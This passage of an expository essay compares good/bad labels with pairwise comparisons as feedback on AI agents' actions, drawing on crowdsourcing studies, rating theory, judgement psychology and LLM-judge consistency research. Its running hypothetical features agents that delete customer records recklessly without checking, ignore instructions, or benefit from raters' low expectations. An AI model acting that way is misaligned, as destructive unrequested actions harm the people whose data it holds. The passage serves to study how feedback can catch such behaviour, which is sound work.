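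Comparisons cover the actions in fewer judgements, since about 1,500 pairs contain 2,995 deletions. But when the destructive deletion appears, the data will show only that it lost to the other one, as one action does in every pair. A harm this rare is almost impossible to detect in comparison data unless the rater can also flag it.

### Scores and comparisons on Mechanical Turk

In these calculations, the rater has the same 5% error rate in both formats, but people may be more accurate in one than in the other. Anyone with two numerical scores can see which is higher, so asking for scores might seem at least as informative as asking for comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

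They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, at 20 cents per worker. Each worker received one of two versions at random. One asked for numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The other put the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted the errors in both versions. The expanded paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revised several of the results. For distances between cities, for example, the error rate from numbers fell from 46% to 20%. The revised figures are:

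| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
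| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in six of the seven tasks, so scores do not always capture everything a comparison would. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The clearest gains were in judging circles and piano notes. Judging taglines and search results is more like rating an agent, and in those tasks the differences were small and in opposite directions. Those two tasks had no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

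The times cover a whole task, and the comparison version grouped the questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored, and each comparison took about as long as each score, or somewhat longer.

Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparing gives better estimates overall. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison adds noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between two qualities and reports only which item came out ahead. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is

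σ_c² × d/n for scores, and C × σ² × d/n for comparisons.

The errors from labels and from comparisons shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so which format is better depends on the noise and on how widely quality varies, not on the size of the dataset.

C is hard to determine. Shah and colleagues proved in the earlier paper that it lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the furthest that any item may lie from average quality. These bounds are loose. With B and σ both equal to 1, comparing is guaranteed to be better only when σ_c is above about 100, and scoring only when σ_c is below about 0.004. The expanded paper leaves the exact boundary open. For a large number of items that are close in quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives C = π/4, so comparing is better whenever σ is less than about 1.13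 times σ_c. Shah and colleagues advise developers to measure the noise first, by trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

The researchers then pooled the answers of five workers at a time for the three tasks where this was possible. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores in all three. For city distances, estimates of the quantities themselves had about half the squared error when they came from comparisons (0.168 against 0.330), and for piano notes they had slightly less. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, scores gave slightly less error.

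None of the seven tasks used good/bad labels, so the experiments don't show whether labels are noisier than comparisons. A label is coarser than a score from 0 to 100, but it may also be easier to give.

### Raters who use the scale differently

The model behind this analysis assumes that a rater's errors are random and average out, which isn't true of a lenient rater who scores everything too high. Organisers of academic conferences have the same problem with reviewers, and it is difficult to correct. John Langford, programme chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Many researchers have concluded that when raters use a scale in unknown ways, only each rater's ranking is worth keeping.

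*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proved that this conclusion is wrong. In its simplest case, there are two items and two raters, and each rater scores one item, assigned at random. Neither rater has compared the two items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scored item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). This method is right more than half the time, no matter how the raters use the scale.

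Suppose a strict manager would give asking first a 4 and archiving a 1, while a lenient one would give them 9 and 7. Asking is the better plan. If the strict manager happens to score asking and the lenient one archiving, archiving leads by 7 to 4, and the method picks asking only 12.5% of the time. If they score the opposite plans, asking leads by 9 to 1, and the method picks it 94.4% of the time. The average across the two cases is 53.5%. The gap is bigger when the scores are in the right order because the strict manager then lowers the worse plan's score and the lenient one raises the better plan's.

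Wang and Shah show that the randomness is essential, because no fixed rule can beat guessing in every case, not even choosing the higher score. However many raters there are, choosing the item with the higher mean or median score may still do no better than a coin toss. One extreme rater, for example, can determine which mean is higher.

The guarantee holds only if raters receive items at random and each rater's score always rises when quality rises. Wang and Shah allow random noise in the scores, but they exclude quick online microtasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings, so their theorem does not conflict with the Mechanical Turk results. The advantage is modest. In a simulation where one of the two raters always scored 1 point too high on items worth between 0 and 1, the method cut the error of guessing by about 9%. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it cut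 the error by about 25%, although choosing the higher score would have removed it.

Good/bad labels break the second condition, because two actions of different quality often receive the same label. The theorem extends to such labels only when at least one manager's acceptance threshold lies between the qualities of the two plans. In that case, choosing the plan labelled "good", and tossing a coin when the labels match, is right more than half the time. If neither threshold lies between them, using the labels is no better than guessing.

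Ordering two similar actions from good/bad labels can take many raters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies how many people it takes to rank items this way when each person has their own unknown threshold for "good". Suppose thresholds are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and two actions differ in quality by 0.02. Each person who labels both has a 2% chance of separating them, so it takes 149 people for a 95% chance that at least one does. A single accurate comparison would settle the order. A scale with k levels gives each person k − 1 thresholds and reduces the number of people needed by about that factor, so 38 are enough with five levels.

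### Labelling first and comparing later

Labels are better for finding acceptable actions and comparisons are better for ranking them, so a developer may want both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents SCoRa, a model that learns one set of scores from both kinds of feedback. Like *Safe RLHF*, SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. It estimates that item's score, which represents the raters' shared threshold, from the data, whereas *Safe RLHF* fixes the score at zero.

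Fageot and colleagues first simulated ratings and comparisons of 100 items, with both formats requiring equal effort. They chose the items to judge at random. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix recovered the true scores about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone after the researchers changed the task. They measured accuracy mainly on the best items, included a few items that were far better than the rest, and used the ratings to choose comparisons, so that highly rated items were compared with each other more often. In one version, both kinds of judgement were binary, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the model was given each item's group, out of five. With the largest budget, accuracy (a weighted correlation with the true scores) was about 0.6 with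 either format alone and over 0.9 with both. The exact proportions made little difference as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget.

That budget would have allowed 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than anyone is likely to collect for one agent action. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several independent ratings of the same item from the same person seems unrealistic. They also point out that most of the effort of judging a long text or video goes into reading or watching it. The same is true of an agent's trajectory. A rater who has just spent ten minutes reviewing one can label it in a second and can compare it with another she already knows in little more time, but comparing it with an unfamiliar one takes another ten minutes.

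*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) considers much smaller budgets. The task is to find the best few items in a pool of 10 to 160, using thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. In the main simulations, a rating is right 75% of the time and costs 1 unit, a comparison is right 85% of the time and costs 2 or 3 units, and the budget is 4 units per item. After every answer, the algorithm looks for items that may be on the wrong side of the cutoff, then requests the judgement that should most reduce the expected size of such errors per unit of cost.

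The algorithm started with ratings without being instructed to. In a typical case, it used most of the first half of its budget on ratings, which it spread almost evenly over the items at first and then increasingly gave to the better ones. In the second half, it moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff. Early comparisons are often wasted because two random items may both be far from the top. Later comparisons also give information about items outside the pair being compared. For example, if A has beaten B and C has beaten D, then a win for B over C suggests that A is better than D.

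Goldberger and Rudi measured how much quality was lost by choosing the wrong items. Ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much as the full method, which mixed ratings and comparisons. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mix. When it cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mix, which could switch to the cheaper ratings.

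A developer could get most of this benefit without the algorithm's timing. Goldberger and Rudi tried a fixed schedule that used the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons. The full method beat it in 22 of 24 settings, but by 29% at most. Looking ahead mattered more than timing. A rule that always chose the judgement with the best immediate effect on the shortlist did worse than the full method in 23 of the 24 settings, and by more than 30% in 16 of them. One thumbs-up rarely changes a shortlist, so this rule gives too little weight to the early ratings that make later comparisons useful.

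Some wrong assumptions about raters had little effect on the method's loss. When half the raters were stricter than assumed and half more lenient, the loss changed by less than 7% in either direction. The effect was larger when raters were much more accurate than expected. Good items then quickly collected several thumbs-up, and the algorithm became overconfident and began comparing them too early. This raised the loss by 41% with 80 items and by 74% with 160. Collecting judgements in batches also raises the loss, because the algorithm cannot adjust until a batch is complete. The loss was 5–8% higher with 32 batches than with one judgement at a time, and 31–145% higher with only four. Both papers on combining formats use simulated raters, so these figures depend on the error rates and costs that the researchers chose.

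Neither paper includes an option to choose nothing, which matters when actions are irreversible. Goldberger and Rudi designed their algorithm to give no weight to learning the pool's average quality, which does not affect which items are best. An agent about to delete records needs that information, so an algorithm designed to find the best items may stop collecting labels too early. For such an agent, labelling has to continue until the developer knows whether any plan is acceptable, and only acceptable plans are worth comparing.

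## What happens in a rater's mind when judging one thing alone or two side by side

The calculations so far treat a rater's mistakes as random noise. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1920s, and many are systematic. In particular, a person who judges one thing alone usually compares it with something anyway, such as the last item she saw or an alternative she imagines, so a good/bad label often contains a comparison that isn't recorded.

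### How a comparison cancels the rater's mood

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days does not always pick the same one. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that each look at a sample produces a slightly different impression of its quality. The impressions of one sample follow a normal distribution around its usual value S, with a standard deviation of σ. The person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone's law works back from how often A wins to the gap between the two usual values:

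S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here x is the win rate converted into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%), and r is the correlation between the two impressions. The Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same but uses a slightly different curve.

The correlation r between a rater's impressions of two samples gives comparisons an advantage over labels. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, and the extra merit cancels when she compares them. Suppose A is better than B by one unit, and her impressions of each have a standard deviation of one unit. If the two impressions vary independently, she picks A 76% of the time. If mood causes most of the variation, so that r is 0.8, she picks A 94% of the time. The effect of mood doesn't cancel when she labels one sample alone, so if A is half a unit above a fixed acceptance threshold, she calls it good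 69% of the time, whatever causes the variation.

Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very good sample makes its neighbour look worse and so exaggerates the gap. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting.

A win rate can also mislead when some options are harder to judge than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three samples. B beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B 71% of the time. But because impressions of the better samples vary more, the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. The manager's impressions of a permanent deletion may also vary more, because they depend on which future use of the records comes to mind. If so, the rate at which archiving beats deletion understates how much better archiving is.

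### Judging one thing by the last thing

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people assigned numbers to things they saw, heard or tasted one at a time. In one experiment, listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to identify six tones perfectly. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and about 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. People can tell apart many more tones when they hear them in pairs.

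Miller's limit of six or seven categories is an argument against asking for scores out of 100, but not against good/bad labels, which never carry more than 1 bit. The limit also applies only to things that differ in one respect. When a dot's position in a square varied in two dimensions, people could identify 24 positions (4.6 bits), although two separate judgements of position should have given 6.5 bits. Agents' trajectories differ in many respects, so the limit may not apply to them.

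Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people in these experiments never use an absolute scale. In their model, a person judges how far the current item is from the previous one and adjusts the previous answer:

answer = previous correct answer + (perceived difference ÷ size of one step) + noise.

In one model, people number a tone by comparing it with the previous one. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, the person answers 6. In a test of the model, 120 students numbered tones from a set of six, eight or ten, and learned the correct number after each answer. The students made many errors, but they mistook the direction of the change from the previous tone in only 1.2% of their answers.

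Raters of AI agents seldom learn the correct answer. Stewart and colleagues assume that a person without feedback starts from her own previous answer, so one mistake leads to another. In their simulation of a listener identifying ten tones, removing feedback reduced the information each answer carried about the current tone from 1.23 bits to 0.73. The information carried over from the previous answer rose from 0.05 bits to 0.82, so the previous answer affected the next one more than the tone did. These figures are simulated, but real listeners also rely more on their previous answers when they get no feedback.

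The same researchers had already tested a task closer to good/bad labeling. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2002), ten students sorted ten tones into a low group (1 to 5) and a high group (6 to 10). After the first few trials, about 90% of answers were correct, but students mislabeled tone 5 as high more often when it followed tone 1 than when it followed tone 10. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of tones, the effect was about half as large.

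By analogy, a manager may label an agent's unrequested archiving "good" if she has just watched another agent wipe the payroll table, but "bad" if she has just reviewed one that asked a sensible question first. Labels for the same behaviour can therefore differ depending on what the rater reviewed just before it.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people judge an item only by comparing it with previous ones, as the relative model holds. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to state the size of the jump from one line length to the next, which the model requires them to estimate. People did this badly, and their errors did not resemble those of people identifying lines. The researchers concluded that people compare each line with a remembered set. Earlier critics had argued that the model failed to predict people's higher accuracy after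 large jumps. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this, although it underestimates the effect. Guest and colleagues judge that the evidence leans slightly towards some absolute memory. Both sides accept that the previous item influences the current answer, which is enough to cause a problem for labels.

### Qualities that mean little on their own

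The difficulty of judging one thing alone can even reverse a preference. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, the average offer was $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. Chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in ten, but a reversal as large as the one between the two conditions less than one time in a thousand.

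Hsee explained that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A person who sees one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, until a second one gives them a number of entries to compare. Hsee used this explanation to predict another reversal. He asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had high grades and had written 10 KY programs, and the other had lower grades and had written 70. Students also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. As predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered more for high grades, and those who saw both leaned towards experience.

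In these examples, a reasonable person could prefer either option. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, used options where one was clearly better. He had 69 students value two servings of ice cream, 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup. When the servings were seen alone, students valued the smaller one at $2.26 and the larger one at $1.66. When the servings were seen together, they valued the larger one at $1.85 and the smaller one at $1.56. In the same paper, people who saw a single set of crockery valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones.

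Hsee also found that 83 students rated a friend who gave a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave a $55 coat (5.63 against 5.00, out of 6), because the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this study with more than 7,000 people and found an effect of about the same size.

An agent's log can contain flaws that are easy to notice but matter little. Suppose one agent deletes 4,000 records, and its log ends with "completed, 0 errors". Another archives them, and its log contains three harmless warnings. A manager who sees only one log knows that warnings are bad, but she may not know whether it matters that staff can retrieve the records within a day. Judging each log alone, she may label the deletion "good" and the archiving "bad". With both logs in front of her, she can see that the two agents freed the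 same amount of space and that only the archived records can be recovered.

### Feelings rank better than they measure

A rater with little time may label an action by how it makes her feel. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) argue in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment* that feelings rank things better than they measure them. They tested this in six studies.

In the first study, 539 people chose between ranking and rating. For photographs of faces, 60% preferred to rank attractiveness and rate intelligence, while 28% preferred the opposite. The results for food and gadgets were similar, with smaller gaps. In the second study, 92 people tried both methods on faces. Of those judging attractiveness, 60% thought ranking was the better fit, compared with 36% of those judging intelligence. In the third, 99 students judged pictures of pastries. The smell of fresh pastry in the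 room made them more confident in their rankings but not in their ratings.

The fourth study looked for signs that people rank options even when asked only to rate each one separately. Students used sliders to rate twelve people, either as possible dates or as partners for a class project. Those rating dates were less likely than those rating project partners to work through the photographs in the order on the screen. They also remembered better where their favourites had appeared and how they had ordered them. This suggests that they were comparing the people with one another.

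In the fifth study, 815 people judged pictures by feeling or by reasoning and then said what they would pay for a bundle of DVDs. Among those who had neither ranked nor rated the pictures, the feeling group offered 55% more for ten DVDs than for five, and the reasoning group offered 136% more. Across both groups, people offered 50% more for ten DVDs than for five if they had practiced ranking, and 90% more if they had practiced rating. The sixth study linked the same tendency to how feelings about an outcome depend on what people compare it with.

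The evidence for this theory is moderate. Several results only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, and the most important one in the DVD study explained less than 1% of the variation in prices. If the theory is right, a manager who labels a deletion by how alarmed she feels may react almost as strongly to losing 400 records as to losing 4,000, and her alarm will also depend on what she thinks could have happened instead.

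### The alternative that the rater imagines

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that people think of such alternatives after an event, prompted by the event itself. They recall similar events and imagine how this one could have gone differently, and it seems normal or surprising by comparison. People find it easier to imagine an unusual event going the usual way than a usual event going an unusual way. In one example, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift and is robbed. Most people expect Jones to feel more regret, because they can easily imagine him driving past as he normally does. Hsee used the theory to explain the scarf and the coat, since people who see one coat spontaneously think of other coats.

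This gives a new meaning to the acceptance threshold t. If the rater judges an action against an imagined alternative, t is the quality of that alternative. In the warranty example, where archiving scored −2, the chance that a manager calls it "good" then depends on what she imagines:

| What the manager imagines instead | Its quality | Chance that she calls archiving "good" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the records | −5 | 95% |
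| The agent does nothing | 0 | 12% |
| The agent asks her first | 1 | 5% |

The agent's habits can influence which alternative the manager imagines. If it usually asks first, she easily imagines it asking and judges the archiving harshly, but if it usually deletes, she may be relieved that it only archived. An agent with a record of bad behaviour could therefore get better labels for the same action.

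### Judging a deletion once the result is known

An action's outcome affects both the alternative that a rater imagines and her opinion of the decision. For example, a reckless agent deletes all 4,000 of a company's customer records without looking at them, which carries a 20% chance of destroying something the company needs, but nobody ever misses them. A careful agent faced with the same task checks the retention rules, tests a sample and gets the manager's written approval before deleting the records, which cuts the risk to 1%. An auditor then asks for an invoice that was in one of them.

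*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker could not have known it in advance. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions and their results. In one, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died, although the risk was the same. Students who were asked said that results should not count. When judging gambles, students also rated a person's thinking as better when the option he had turned down went badly. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with nearly 700 people online and again found the bias.

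Outcome bias leads the manager to label the reckless deletion "good" and the careful one "bad". If she labels one deletion of each kind purely by its result, there is only a 0.8% chance that she reverses them this way. There is a 79% chance that she calls both good, so the more common problem is that recklessness gets the same reward as care. Over 1,000 deletions of each kind, about 200 reckless ones and 10 careful ones would do harm, so labels based on results would eventually reveal the difference, but only after the harm was done.

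It is sometimes reasonable to consider the result. Baron and Hershey told their students the risks, but a manager may not know how carefully the agent worked. Suppose that half of all deletions are reckless, and that the chance a deletion was reckless rises to 95% if it does harm but only falls to 45% if it doesn't. The manager then has good reason to suspect carelessness after a bad result, but learns little about the agent's care from a good one. Once she has read the log and knows what the agent checked, the result should no longer change her view of the decision.

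*Hindsight bias* affects her memory of the risk itself. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a historical conflict and told some how it had ended. Those who were told rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did, whether or not the report was true, and were largely unaware that it had influenced them. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of the bias and found a modest average effect.

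After the auditor's request, the manager may feel that anyone could have predicted it, although she approved the deletion herself. The careful agent's 1% risk now looks like negligence. When nothing goes wrong, the reckless agent's 20% risk looks like no risk at all. Telling her to ignore the result and consider only the risk will not fully correct her label, because the result has already changed her estimate of the risk.

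People also tend to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act, which psychologists call *omission bias*. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing as the opponent orders it. Many students thought recommending it was worse, although his intention and the result were the same. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the study and found the same bias.

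This makes the careful deletion look even worse, because the agent acted and harm followed. It doesn't change how the reckless deletion looks, because that caused no harm. A third agent might ignore the instruction and leave the records in place, where thieves later steal them. The manager may judge that agent leniently, or never label it, because nothing happened on the day it ignored the instruction.

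Omission bias also undermines the correction for strict and lenient raters, which uses their labels for doing nothing as a baseline. If the manager's threshold is one unit lower for omissions than for actions, every action appears one unit worse than it is. Asking, which is worth 1, then appears to be worth 0, so the agent has no reason to ask. Some of this leniency is justified when actions are irreversible, because an agent that waits can usually still delete the records tomorrow. The developer should include that option in the value of waiting and treat only the leniency beyond it as bias.

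### Where comparisons mislead

Seeing two options together doesn't always produce a better judgement. Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White on settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. Most people preferred the first when they saw both, but most rated the second higher when they saw one at a time. The comparison drew attention to the extra $100 and away from fairness, and it isn't obvious which judgement was right. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many such reversals, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable.

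Which format works better may depend on how people will encounter the result. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one. Suppose an agent drafts two emails to customers, one listing six ways to keep an account open and the other listing four. A manager who sees both may pick the one with six, but each customer will read only one email and may care more about whether it is clear. Side-by-side comparison is the better guide for damage such as a lost invoice, which stays lost whether or not anybody compares it with anything.

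Comparisons can also create a preference where the rater had none. Thurstone's law applies to judges who cannot answer "equal" and assumes they are equally likely to pick either of two equal options. But a manager with no preference between two archiving plans may always pick the one with the shorter log. The learner then infers a large difference in quality because one plan wins every time.

A rater's choice between two plans can also depend on a third. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. For example, an agent might propose either archiving records, which is slow but keeps them retrievable, or deleting them, which is fast but permanent. If it also proposes deleting them in small batches, which is just as permanent as ordinary deletion and somewhat slower, ordinary deletion could look more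 attractive, even though the new plan gives no reason to prefer it to archiving. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found this effect when options were described in numbers, as an agent's plans often are, but often failed to reproduce it when people saw pictures of the options or tried them.

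## How consistent people and AI judges are in each format

Mood, context and knowledge of the outcome can change a rater's answer. To find out how much this affects the feedback they collect, developers usually check whether it is consistent, which can mean four things.

| Measure | How a developer checks it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | Show a rater the same item again later | The manager calls a deletion "good" on Monday and "bad" on Thursday, having learned nothing new |
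| Agreement between raters | Show several raters the same item | One manager calls archiving "good" and another calls it "bad" |
| Agreement between formats | Collect ratings and comparisons of the same items | She rates archiving above deleting, but picks deleting when she compares them |
| Freedom from cycles | Collect every comparison among three or more items | She prefers asking to archiving, archiving to deleting, and deleting to asking |

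Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their second rating was always within one point of the first. But different annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator seems to have had a fairly stable idea of similarity that the others didn't share.

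People's preferences between two answers can also change when they judge them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people and pairs, the overall rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The two studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, so they don't show which format is more stable.

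Inconsistent raters can also change the overall verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so these raters' answers probably leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that a consistent rater may be judging the wrong thing, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

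### When 90% agreement means little

High agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are reliable when nearly every label is "good". Suppose again that 97% of an agent's actions are acceptable, and that two raters each independently mislabel 5% of actions. They give the same label 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a third rater who called everything "good" without looking would match either of them more often, 92.3% of the time.

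*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater used "good" and "bad" as often as she does now, but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Each careful rater says "good" 92.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance 0.923² + 0.077² = 85.8% of the time. Their kappa is (0.905 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.33. The rater who never looks has a kappa of exactly 0 with either of them.

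Kappa also depends on the share of actions that are acceptable. If half were acceptable, the same two raters would still agree 90.5% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would fall to 50% and their kappa would rise to 0.81. Comparing kappas across formats can therefore be misleading. When the order of the options is random, each side of a comparison wins about half the time, so comparisons can have a higher kappa than labels even if the raters are equally careful.

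For irreversible actions, the rate at which raters agree on "bad" is more useful. In the example, the first rater marks 77 of every 1,000 actions as bad, and the second agrees on only 29 or 30 of them (38%).

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they know about a person's preferences, the annotators agreed on all 400 judgements of whether a preference still held. Their kappa was undefined because they had used only one label, which made the expected agreement 100% too and the formula 0 divided by 0. Their agreement on 400 ordinary cases is no evidence that they would agree on an exception. When they had to mark every acceptable reply to a request, they chose exactly the same set 62% of the time.

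### Rating and comparing the same answers

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, a rater's scores would predict which of two answers she prefers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People and GPT-3.5 rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer had also won the comparison. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 that GPT-3.5 judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages, but its tables give them this way round.)

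| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and GPT-3.5 gave mostly 5s and 6s, so many pairs had equal ratings. GPT-3.5 also compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. Answers in the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than those in the consistent pairs, so many of the inconsistencies involved only small differences in quality.

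Ties explain only part of the disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of the pairs that people judged and 38% of those that GPT-3.5 judged, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Kappa for the full set of results is only about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

Some of this disagreement would exist within a single format. Agreement between one annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even when a tie on one side counted as half a match. The format also seems to change what people notice. In one example, people who rated answers one at a time marked down a dense answer for not following the instructions, while people who compared it with a duller answer preferred the dense one. We would expect reversals like this from Hsee's work on qualities that are hard to judge alone.

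Ties can also account for most of the disagreement between raters. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers, choosing "better", "same" or "worse". The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group said "same" and the other picked a winner.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. They tested the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5 points and the comparisons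 model raised it by 4.3. Each format favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of data, but the 0.7-point lead under ratings is too small to mean much. The 5.9-point lead under comparisons is better evidence that a developer who trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate the improvement.

AI judges still contradict themselves across formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, and their scores out of five conflicted with their comparisons in 23–37% of pairs. As in the earlier study, a tie in only one format counted as a conflict. A judge may output "4" whether it gives nearly all its probability to 4 or splits it almost evenly between 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues therefore had the judges score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This cut conflicts from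 23.3% to 14.9% for the most consistent judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

### Cycles and close calls

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a test that the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised for human judges and researchers can also use on AI judges. The test counts *circular triads*, sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The four options in the customer-records example contain four sets of three, and a manager who chose by tossing a coin would make one of them circular on average. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible, which is two for four options. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a version that allows ties and counts how many verdicts would have to change to put all the items in order.

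Good/bad labels can't form a cycle, because each one concerns a single action. The lack of cycles is therefore not evidence that raters are more careful when labelling than when comparing.

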